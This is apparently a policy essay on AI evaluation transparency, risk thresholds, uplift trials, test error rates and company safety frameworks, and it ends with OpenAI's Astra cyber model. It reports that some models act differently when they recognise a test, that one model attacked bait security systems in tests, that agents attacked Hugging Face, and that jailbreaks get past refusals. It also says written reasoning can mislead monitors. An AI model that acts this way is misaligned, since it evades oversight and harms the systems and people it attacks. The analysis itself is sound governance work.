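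The EU code comes closest to what Khan wants. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports unredacted, except where national-security law requires redactions. Several American developers have agreed to follow the code, which weakens any argument that such disclosure would be unworkable in the United States.

Filing with a regulator also has limits. A regulator with no technical staff may store the document without reviewing it. A collection of every developer's secrets would be an obvious target for spies. The regulator can only compare its copy with the published one, so it won't find a failed test that the company never wrote up. And since the public doesn't see the regulator's copy, it has to trust the regulator as well as the company.

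New York may be the state best placed to try it. Its new office can make rules, and large developers must each pay a proportionate share of the office's running costs, so it can hire people who understand the reports without having to depend on annual appropriations. Lawyers would need to determine whether its rulemaking power allows it to demand unredacted copies.

Anthropic's framework relies on the independent evaluator to do this work. The evaluator would know more about AI than most officials and would publish an opinion, but could not order the developer to restore a redacted passage. A regulator could have that power but may lack the expertise. The two would work well together, with the evaluator identifying the redactions that matter and the regulator deciding whether to allow them.

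### When governments withhold results

In 2026 the US government was responsible for much of the secrecy about AI evaluations, although most disclosure proposals assume that companies hide information and governments make it public.

CAISI, as the federal testing centre was then called, stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By November the centre had not resumed publishing the reports, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about it.

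The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in the same month that Congress started asking, but didn't publish that either. CBS News reported on 10 September 2026 that the framework was still unavailable to the public. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. It reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had declined to produce key documents. The refusal was in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

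Some of this secrecy can be defended. A test of whether a model can break into power stations may contain real knowledge about power stations. If the government published its questions, developers could train models to get whatever result they wanted, and foreign states would learn which abilities American officials can detect. If officials reported that one model was unusually good at finding software flaws, criminals would know which model to use. Developers give the centre their unreleased models voluntarily, and they might stop if officials published every weakness.

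The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is only partly fair. Some findings about AI could help readers cause harm, unlike crash-test ratings, so a government would be careless to publish them all.

But these arguments mainly justify keeping the test questions secret and delaying the release of some results. They do much less to justify withholding a summary of how a released model performed, which CAISI had published before. They are weakest as reasons to withhold the framework itself, because the public could know who runs the tests, what kinds of risk they cover, how long they take and what happens after a bad result without seeing the test questions. Without that information, neither voters nor Congress can easily tell how much a voluntary system requires of companies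 or whether they are complying with it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. It examines the classified tests of cyber capability that Executive Order 14409 set up in June. The order does not publicly define the models it covers. The director of the National Security Agency can both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. No outside party with technical expertise checks the decision, so if the standard were badly designed, its designers would be the people most likely to notice.

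The federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards independently. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts, already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision, and the federation doesn't ask the government to publish the tests. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive early access to powerful models, because outsiders can't currently judge whether a company qualifies.

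A second opinion from the centres would catch some technical errors at modest cost, since they already employ suitable staff. It would do less about political pressure, because a centre that depends on the Defense Department for most of its work may hesitate to embarrass it. If the second opinion were also classified, it would do little to reassure people who worry about CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House. Outsiders could learn about a disagreement without learning any secrets if the assessors could state publicly whether they agreed with the government's decision, as METR can say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

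## How a risk threshold is set and tested

A regulator who can read every unredacted test result still needs a rule for deciding which results call for action. Lawmakers can base this rule, called a risk threshold, on the computing power that went into a model, the size of the company, what the model can do, or the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

The choice of threshold matters because the same model can exceed one and fall below another. Suppose a company that earns $300 million a year from AI trains a model with 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a trial, 25 per cent of beginners complete a difficult laboratory task with the model's help, compared with 10 per cent without it. The company's filters block 95 per cent of harmful requests. The model would exceed a threshold of 10^25 operations but not one of 10^26, and a revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt the company.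 The model would also exceed a limit of 10 percentage points on the improvement in beginners' success rate, but it might not exceed a limit on the risk that remains after filtering, if the regulator trusted the filters.

### Four kinds of threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. If it plans to run 10,000 chips for 60 days and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total will be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But compute measures only what went into the model, and a more efficient developer can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

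Company size is usually measured by revenue or spending, which accountants already record. A size threshold also spares new companies from hiring compliance staff before they have many customers. But a company's size gives a regulator no information about any particular model. AI revenue also has to be defined. If an office software package includes an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of the subscription price counts as AI revenue.

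A capability threshold is based on a model's result on a test. In 2023 Anthropic gave examples of what such tests could measure, such as how far a model can shift the beliefs of a varied group of people and whether it can upload itself to the internet and earn money. Anthropic also suggested testing saved versions of a model during training, which would give some warning before the model is finished.

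An estimate of risk after safeguards starts from capability and adds how many people would try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards would stop them. In its simplest form:

extra successful attacks per year = people who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success

If 200 people a year would try, 5 per cent of them would get past the filters, and the model would raise their chance of success by 2 percentage points, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Without filters, or if someone stole the model's weights and ran it elsewhere, it would be four a year. This estimate comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is also the easiest to get badly wrong, because nobody knows how many people would try. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have developers publish an assessment of the remaining risk in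 four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

| Threshold | Cost of measuring it | Earliest point | Wrongly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Before training | Large models with harmless uses | Dangerous models from efficient developers |
| Company size | Very low | Before training | Big companies with ordinary products | Small companies with dangerous models |
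| Measured capability | Moderate for written tests, high for trials with people | Partway through training | Models that pass the test but can't do the real task | Models whose abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| Estimated risk after safeguards | High | Usually just before release | Models whose safeguards work better than assessors think | Models whose safeguards fail or whose weights someone steals |

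A regulator could use compute or company size to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. This keeps costs down, but a dangerous model below the compute or size threshold would never be tested, even though testing is the better measure of risk. The regulator therefore has to set that threshold low.

### The 10^26 and 10^25 figures

In its 2023 comment to NTIA, Anthropic argued against relying on thresholds for model size or computing power because they "change rapidly as the state-of-the-art shifts" and would cover either too many models or too few. It said regulators should look at what models of any size can do. In answers to two other questions, however, it proposed that a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) should be grounds for a review, and that developers should register such runs with their government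 beforehand.

Anthropic called the figure a rough proxy for use until better evaluations existed. The two positions are consistent if the figure only decides which models get examined, because examining a harmless model would only cause some delay. But Anthropic did not say when to stop using the proxy. Its June 2026 framework still relies on compute, with a figure one-tenth as large.

The framework covers a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says in the framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a capability threshold may make sense over time. In three years, the capability threshold has gone from the main proposal to a possible later addition.

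Without the money test, the lower figure would put a fairly small company under the same duties as Google. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that is about $14 million of computing, which many companies and some governments could afford. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $140 million. But the test would also exempt a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending, even if it trained a model far above 10^25 FLOP.

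The higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that these models had used less compute than that, counting the later stages of training as well as the first, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models.

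Under the 2023 stopgap, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would therefore have gone without the review it had proposed. California's SB 53, which is already in force, has the same problem. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so on a plain reading, a Claude model trained with fewer does not need the public summary of risk assessments that the law requires at release. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could decide not to.

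"Most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the statement could be true even if the newest and largest Claude models had used more. Those exceptions might be the models a regulator most needs to see. Even so, a rule that covered only them would have missed others that were at the frontier when they came out.

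The 10^25 figure does better, at least for now. Anthropic easily meets the money test, and because the framework's rule applies to developers, having some small models would not exempt the company. When Anthropic proposed the lower number in June, it knew its own compute totals, but legislators and the public did not. The framework says only that the scope reflects Anthropic's current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. Before choosing a figure, a legislature should probably ask every frontier developer for its compute totals.

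If training becomes more efficient at any steady rate, a fixed threshold will eventually miss the models it was meant to catch. For example, if the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate), matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in June 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in June 2026, which is below even the new threshold. backslashN was worried about international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models.

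Some researchers hope to base thresholds on pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. It reflects efficiency gains that a compute count does not, and developers already measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

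In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in how much they can help an attacker. Labs would also have to measure loss on the same text for their figures to be comparable. Loss is a better early warning than compute, but a regulator still can't use it to determine whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

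### From a harm to a cut-off score

To set a capability threshold, regulators have to get from a harm they fear to a number on a test. Uplift is a useful example. It is the amount by which a model improves a person's performance over what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the harm, such as a person with no laboratory training producing a dangerous virus.
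2. Work out what stops most people now, and which ability in a model would remove that obstacle. Here it might be guiding a beginner through laboratory work.
3. Build a test of that ability. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so researchers choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. They give the model to one randomly chosen group and only the internet to another.
4. Decide how much uplift is too much. This is the cut-off.
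5. Set the working limit some way below the cut-off, to allow for errors in the test and for improvements in the model before the next one.

Step 4 is harder than it looks. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try, and 1 per cent of them, or two people, would succeed today. If the public will tolerate at most one more success, the cut-off is an uplift of half a percentage point, which no affordable trial could detect. Researchers therefore use easier tasks, on which perhaps 10 per cent of beginners succeed unaided, and someone has to estimate, largely by guesswork, what a measured gain on the easier tasks implies for the harder one.

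Whoever sets a cut-off also has to state whether it is in percentage points or multiples. Rises from 1 to 3 per cent and from 10 to 30 per cent both triple the success rate, but the first is 2 percentage points and the second is 20.

The research organisation Active Site ran a trial of this kind in 2025. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete hands-on tasks that resembled the steps for recovering a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Some readers concluded that text could not replace practical know-how, which people pick up only through laboratory work. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

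*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a second analysis of the data by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They examined one task in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17 and then join them. Of the 77 people with access to language models, 60 requested materials and 12 finished the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right fragments. Only 21 per cent of those 56 succeeded, so the lab work looked like the main obstacle.

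But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 per cent) did. Choosing fragments is a purely computational step, where a language model should be most useful, but the models often gave bad advice on it. According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

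If all 60 people had received correct advice and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at lab work. Nobody has yet shown that beginners succeed more often with the newer models, since the reanalysis covered the quality of the advice and did not repeat the trial. Still, the reanalysis makes the 2025 result a poor reason to set a relaxed threshold for the models of 2026.

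The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With about 77 people in each group and success rates of around 15 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so a true uplift of 8 points could easily have gone undetected. If the cut-off were 15 points, a cautious regulator would subtract the 11-point margin and act on any measured uplift above 4 points, even though a difference that small could be due to chance in a trial of this size. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require more than 1,000 people in each group, all of them in a laboratory for eight weeks.

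In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what a safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Active Site measured whether beginners with access to mid-2025 models could finish certain tasks in eight weeks. The result supports the claim that those models did not give beginners a very large advantage on those tasks. Claims about trained biologists, or about teams with a year to work, would need a different trial.

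Methods for this work are still unsettled. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found problems at every stage of the research. The solutions they documented include shared libraries of standard tasks, which make different teams' results comparable, and evaluation systems that record which version of everything a study used. Without that record, nobody can tell which model produced the result if a developer updates its model halfway through an eight-week trial, as may happen.

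The NIST draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift", Special Publication 2400-801, is open for comment until late February 2027, so a threshold that took effect before then would have to rely on methods NIST had not finished reviewing. Even a final guide to measuring uplift would leave open how much uplift is too much. The draft's title uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to use that term instead of "AI", but the draft covers the same systems. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from NIH, the US medical research agency, applies the old legal definition of AI to the new term.

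Automated tests, in which a computer gives a model questions and marks the answers, are only slightly more developed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". It asked for comments until the end of March 2026 on a separate draft of voluntary practices. These tests are much cheaper than a trial and take hours instead of months, so a regulator would probably use them first and save trials for models with worrying scores.

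### How often a test gives the wrong answer

Any test will pass some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. If 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, it will pass 4 dangerous models and flag 8 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

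Four of the 76 models that pass are dangerous, and eight of the 24 that the test flags, or a third, are safe. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 5, but whether that is low enough depends on what a dangerous model could do.

These shares depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. Suppose only 2 per cent are dangerous and the test has the same error rates as before. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. This means 86 per cent of flagged models are safe, and developers will complain, with some justification, that the test is usually wrong when it flags a model. Among the models that pass, fewer than one in 200 is dangerous.

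This is another reason to start with a threshold that is cheap to check, such as compute or company size. If it removes models that are almost certainly harmless, dangerous models make up a larger share of those left to test, so a smaller share of the alarms are false. It also saves the money that would be spent testing the harmless models.

A lower cut-off catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. The right balance depends on what happens to flagged models, so that must be decided before anyone can judge the cut-off. If a false alarm delays a product by two months and a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each miss avoided. If flagged models were permanently banned, the regulator would need to accept fewer false alarms.

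Allowing retests makes the system more lenient. Suppose every developer with a flagged model can demand a second test with the same error rates, and the model is cleared if it passes. In the example with 100 models, the second test clears about seven of the eight safe models that were wrongly flagged, as an appeal is meant to do. It also clears about three of the 16 flagged dangerous models, so the number of dangerous models that get through rises from four to about seven. The example assumes that the two tests make independent errors, but retesting makes the system more lenient even without that assumption, unless the second test is much better than the first. A regulator that allows retests should therefore require a stronger second test or lower the cut-off for the first.

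In practice nobody knows the error rates, because there are too few known cases of severe harm from AI to check evaluations against real outcomes, as doctors do with screening tests. Researchers can partly get around this by training models to have harmless hidden abilities and asking another team to find them. If the team finds eight of ten, 80 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the catch rate, although abilities hidden on purpose may be harder or easier to find than those that arise by accident.

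### When testers miss what a model can do

A test often misses a dangerous model because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. They may phrase the questions badly, give up when the model refuses, withhold tools that a real user would have, or allow too few attempts. The number of attempts can greatly change a score. If a model writes a working attack program in one attempt out of ten, a tester who allows one attempt will record a success rate of 10 per cent. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and can run the programs to find one that works.

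Better elicitation raises the catch rate in the table above. If testers work quickly and catch only half of the dangerous models instead of 80 per cent, ten of the 82 models that pass (about 12 per cent) are dangerous, even though the models haven't changed. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can therefore do so by putting less effort into elicitation, without falsifying anything.

Most people who are good at elicitation work for the AI labs, so Anthropic suggested in 2023 that auditors define the goals of an evaluation and the companies run it. But the testers would then work for the company that benefits if they find nothing. Anthropic also suggested that carefully designed liability rules could give companies a reason to test more thoroughly by penalising those that fail to evaluate their models adequately. A simpler check is to have outsiders repeat some of the tests with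 the same access and see whether they get higher scores.

How hard testers should try depends on whose misuse the threshold is meant to prevent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 did much worse on poorly written questions. If the concern is a beginner acting alone, a fair test uses questions a beginner would write. But the expert's result is more relevant if a skilled person publishes good questions for others to copy. The more cautious choice is to base the threshold on the highest score any competent tester can get.

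Models may also behave differently than in ordinary use if they detect signs of testing, so even a well-run test can give a misleadingly reassuring result.

These problems are the main reason for the safety margin in step 5. A margin should also cover changes after the test, since a developer can add tools or loosen a filter without training a new model. A threshold that applied only to newly trained models would miss such changes. In a 2023 comment, Anthropic gave the example of a company that gets dramatically different results after adding or removing a classifier, and said this might call for a new audit.

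### Who sets the line

A law might apply to models that give beginners "substantial help" in making a biological weapon, but that phrase has no practical meaning until someone chooses a test. One agency might use written questions and set the threshold at the average score of professional virologists. Another might run a laboratory trial and set it at a 15-point improvement in beginners' results. A model that answers the questions well but explains things badly to beginners would exceed the first threshold but not the second. The law's wording would be the same in both cases, so critics argue that whoever writes the benchmark decides which models the law covers.

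The argument is right about any law that doesn't specify the test. The same problem had already arisen with car emissions. For years, car makers tuned engines to official emissions tests, and the cars polluted more on the road than in the tests. Governments tightened the legal limits several times, but how much this reduced pollution depended on the details of the test.

Developers are well placed to write the test because they know the most about the models, but they also have the most reason to choose one on which their own models score below the threshold. Large developers might instead prefer a low threshold if the resulting duties would hurt smaller rivals more. Developers already choose both the tests and the limits in their own safety frameworks. Outside firms such as Scale AI, which wrote the questions for the government's chemistry test, have less at stake in any one result, but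 they sell services to the AI industry as well as to the government.

A government agency that writes a test doesn't have to please a customer. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. This prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents outside scientists from examining them. A badly designed question could stay in use for years, and if the score triggered legal duties, a company could become subject to them without being able to find out why. A confidential outside review, like the one the Federation of American Scientists wants for classified cyber tests, would reduce this problem.

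Dividing the decisions would be better still. How much extra risk the public should accept, and how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss, are questions about values, which expertise in chemistry doesn't qualify anyone to settle for everyone else. Elected legislators should answer them in the law, even if only roughly. Scientists in an agency could then choose tests and cut-offs that fit those answers and publish their reasoning so others can challenge it. A separate body could run the tests. By contrast, one official sets the standard and decides the outcome for the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409.

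Legislators could help set the acceptable level of risk even though they move slowly, because that level should change much less often than a benchmark, and they would not have to choose test questions. American courts are a more serious obstacle. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress wants an agency's test to define "substantial help", it should say so in the statute, or a judge may choose the definition instead.

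Anthropic's 2026 framework leans towards having an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with advice from industry, universities, other parts of government and civil society, and with legal safeguards against overbroad discretion. Anthropic would be one of the advisers, and probably one of the best informed. A yearly review may also be too slow. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above the best one the company had released. An agency that had reviewed its criteria in July would not have had to review them again until the following summer.

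## What companies do when a model crosses their own thresholds

Frontier developers began setting their own thresholds while governments were still asking for advice. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, three months after its comment to NTIA. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three policies rely on conditional commitments. If a test shows that a model has a specified capability, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it takes the next step, which may be further training, use by its own staff or release to customers.

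Suppose a company promises not to sell any model that can find unknown security flaws by itself until its filters stop 95 per cent of harmful requests. Customers and regulators then know what to expect, and engineers can start building the filters before they need them. But the promise covers only sales, so the company could keep training the model and let thousands of employees use it without filters.

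### Promises to add safeguards and promises to stop

Promising not to release a dangerous model until its filters work can cost a company much more than promising only to add filters, because the company must also delay the release if the filters are late. If the filters cost $20 million and the model would earn $100 million a month, a three-month delay raises the cost of keeping the promise from $20 million to $320 million. A company that has always added safeguards on time may therefore break its promise the first time they aren't ready.

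The company can also avoid the wait by deciding that weaker filters are enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI decides what is sufficient after it has seen the model and knows what a delay would cost. A figure fixed in advance, such as 95 per cent, makes it harder to settle for weaker filters later, although it may turn out to measure the wrong thing.

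A good commitment also covers inconclusive tests, which are common because of the measurement errors described above. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but waiting for proof would mean doing nothing in most uncertain cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted without waiting for proof when they first reached their important thresholds.

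### Three frameworks and how they have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The table describes OpenAI's April 2025 version and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

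| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Levels | Separate thresholds for particular capabilities | High and Critical | "Critical capability levels" in each area |
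| What crossing a level triggers | Stronger safeguards and a published assessment of the remaining risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A review of the safeguards before release, and before large-scale internal use for some research abilities |
| Who decides | Company leaders, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance councils |
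| How the rules can change | The company revises them and publishes each version | The company revises them, and may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The company revises them periodically |

Anthropic has loosened its policy most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this with a weaker promise to delay if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, so a company in second place would never have to stop.

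Anthropic (2026) justified the change partly by its experience with the policy. It said that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In return it promised more openness, including regular risk reports. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

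Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was never permanently binding. But outsiders could easily have noticed if the company broke it. It is much harder for them to tell whether a company has wrongly judged itself to be behind its competitors.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to Anthropic (2026). The company's August risk report lists a new threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison alongside each new version, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

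In 2025, OpenAI cut its risk levels from four to two, removed persuasion from its main risk categories and added the exception for rivals' releases. To use the exception, OpenAI must meet conditions that include publicly acknowledging that it has changed its requirements. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision mostly tightened its policy, adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and extending safety reviews to some internal uses.

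### The first activations in 2025

Anthropic activated its third safety level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. It added classifiers to block such help and strengthened the protection of the model's weights.

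Eight days before the release, a revised policy had taken effect under which ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have concluded that the old standard was unrealistic, and the timing doesn't prove that it changed the rule so that it could comply. But a company that wanted to avoid a delay could have made the same change, and the public couldn't have known which reason was behind it.

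OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser, as having reached that threshold. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

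In these cases the companies added safeguards without waiting for proof. But there is no public sign that a release had to wait for the safeguards, so the cases tested only the promise to add them, not the promise to stop. The safeguards also had gaps. For example, Anthropic's classifiers missed contractors' conversations until April 2026.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent.

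A model is Critical under OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a complete and novel cyberattack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6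 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Results from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems' security, were slightly less alarming. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On those results alone, OpenAI could have argued for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one. This is evidence that companies don't always interpret ambiguous tests in their own favour.

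OpenAI then had to deal with the risk that criminals would misuse the model or that the model would attack something on its own initiative. In the company's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests reflected real attacks, someone who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that check conversations, more cautious responses for accounts that look risky, and monitors that look for misuse across several conversations.

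To test the second danger, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left nearby security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests, but Astra never did. The result is encouraging, though a model might have behaved better than usual if it recognised the test.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to extend this access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring of the model's complete working record and an alignment test the model had to pass before staff could use it. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning the model writes down. OpenAI's Pachocki has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect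 a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

It is less clear whether the Critical threshold made OpenAI stop anything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached that level. OpenAI did pause some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. But the pause began in late July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical, so the threshold can't have prompted the pause. It may have affected what happened next. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for longer.

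OpenAI restarted its main reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Four days later it announced both that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was never officially Critical and officially not ready at the same time, so outsiders still don't know how long OpenAI would hold back a finished model with inadequate safeguards.

### The UK institute's test

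The strongest outside evidence for the rating came three months later, on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness deliberately left for the model to find.

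| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, though this doesn't prove that it would always succeed. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for almost 60 attempts.

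Real attackers would face several obstacles that the test left out. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. A real security team might notice an intruder who needed 15 hours. Irregular's results suggest that detection could be an obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra scored only 52 per cent at evading it, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

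The institute judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That confirms the capability that triggers OpenAI's commitment, but not that the safeguards are sufficient, because they were off during the tests. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model with a Critical rating about a week later. OpenAI may well have known the results by then, but the public saw them only about two weeks after the launch.

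### The pause of September 2026

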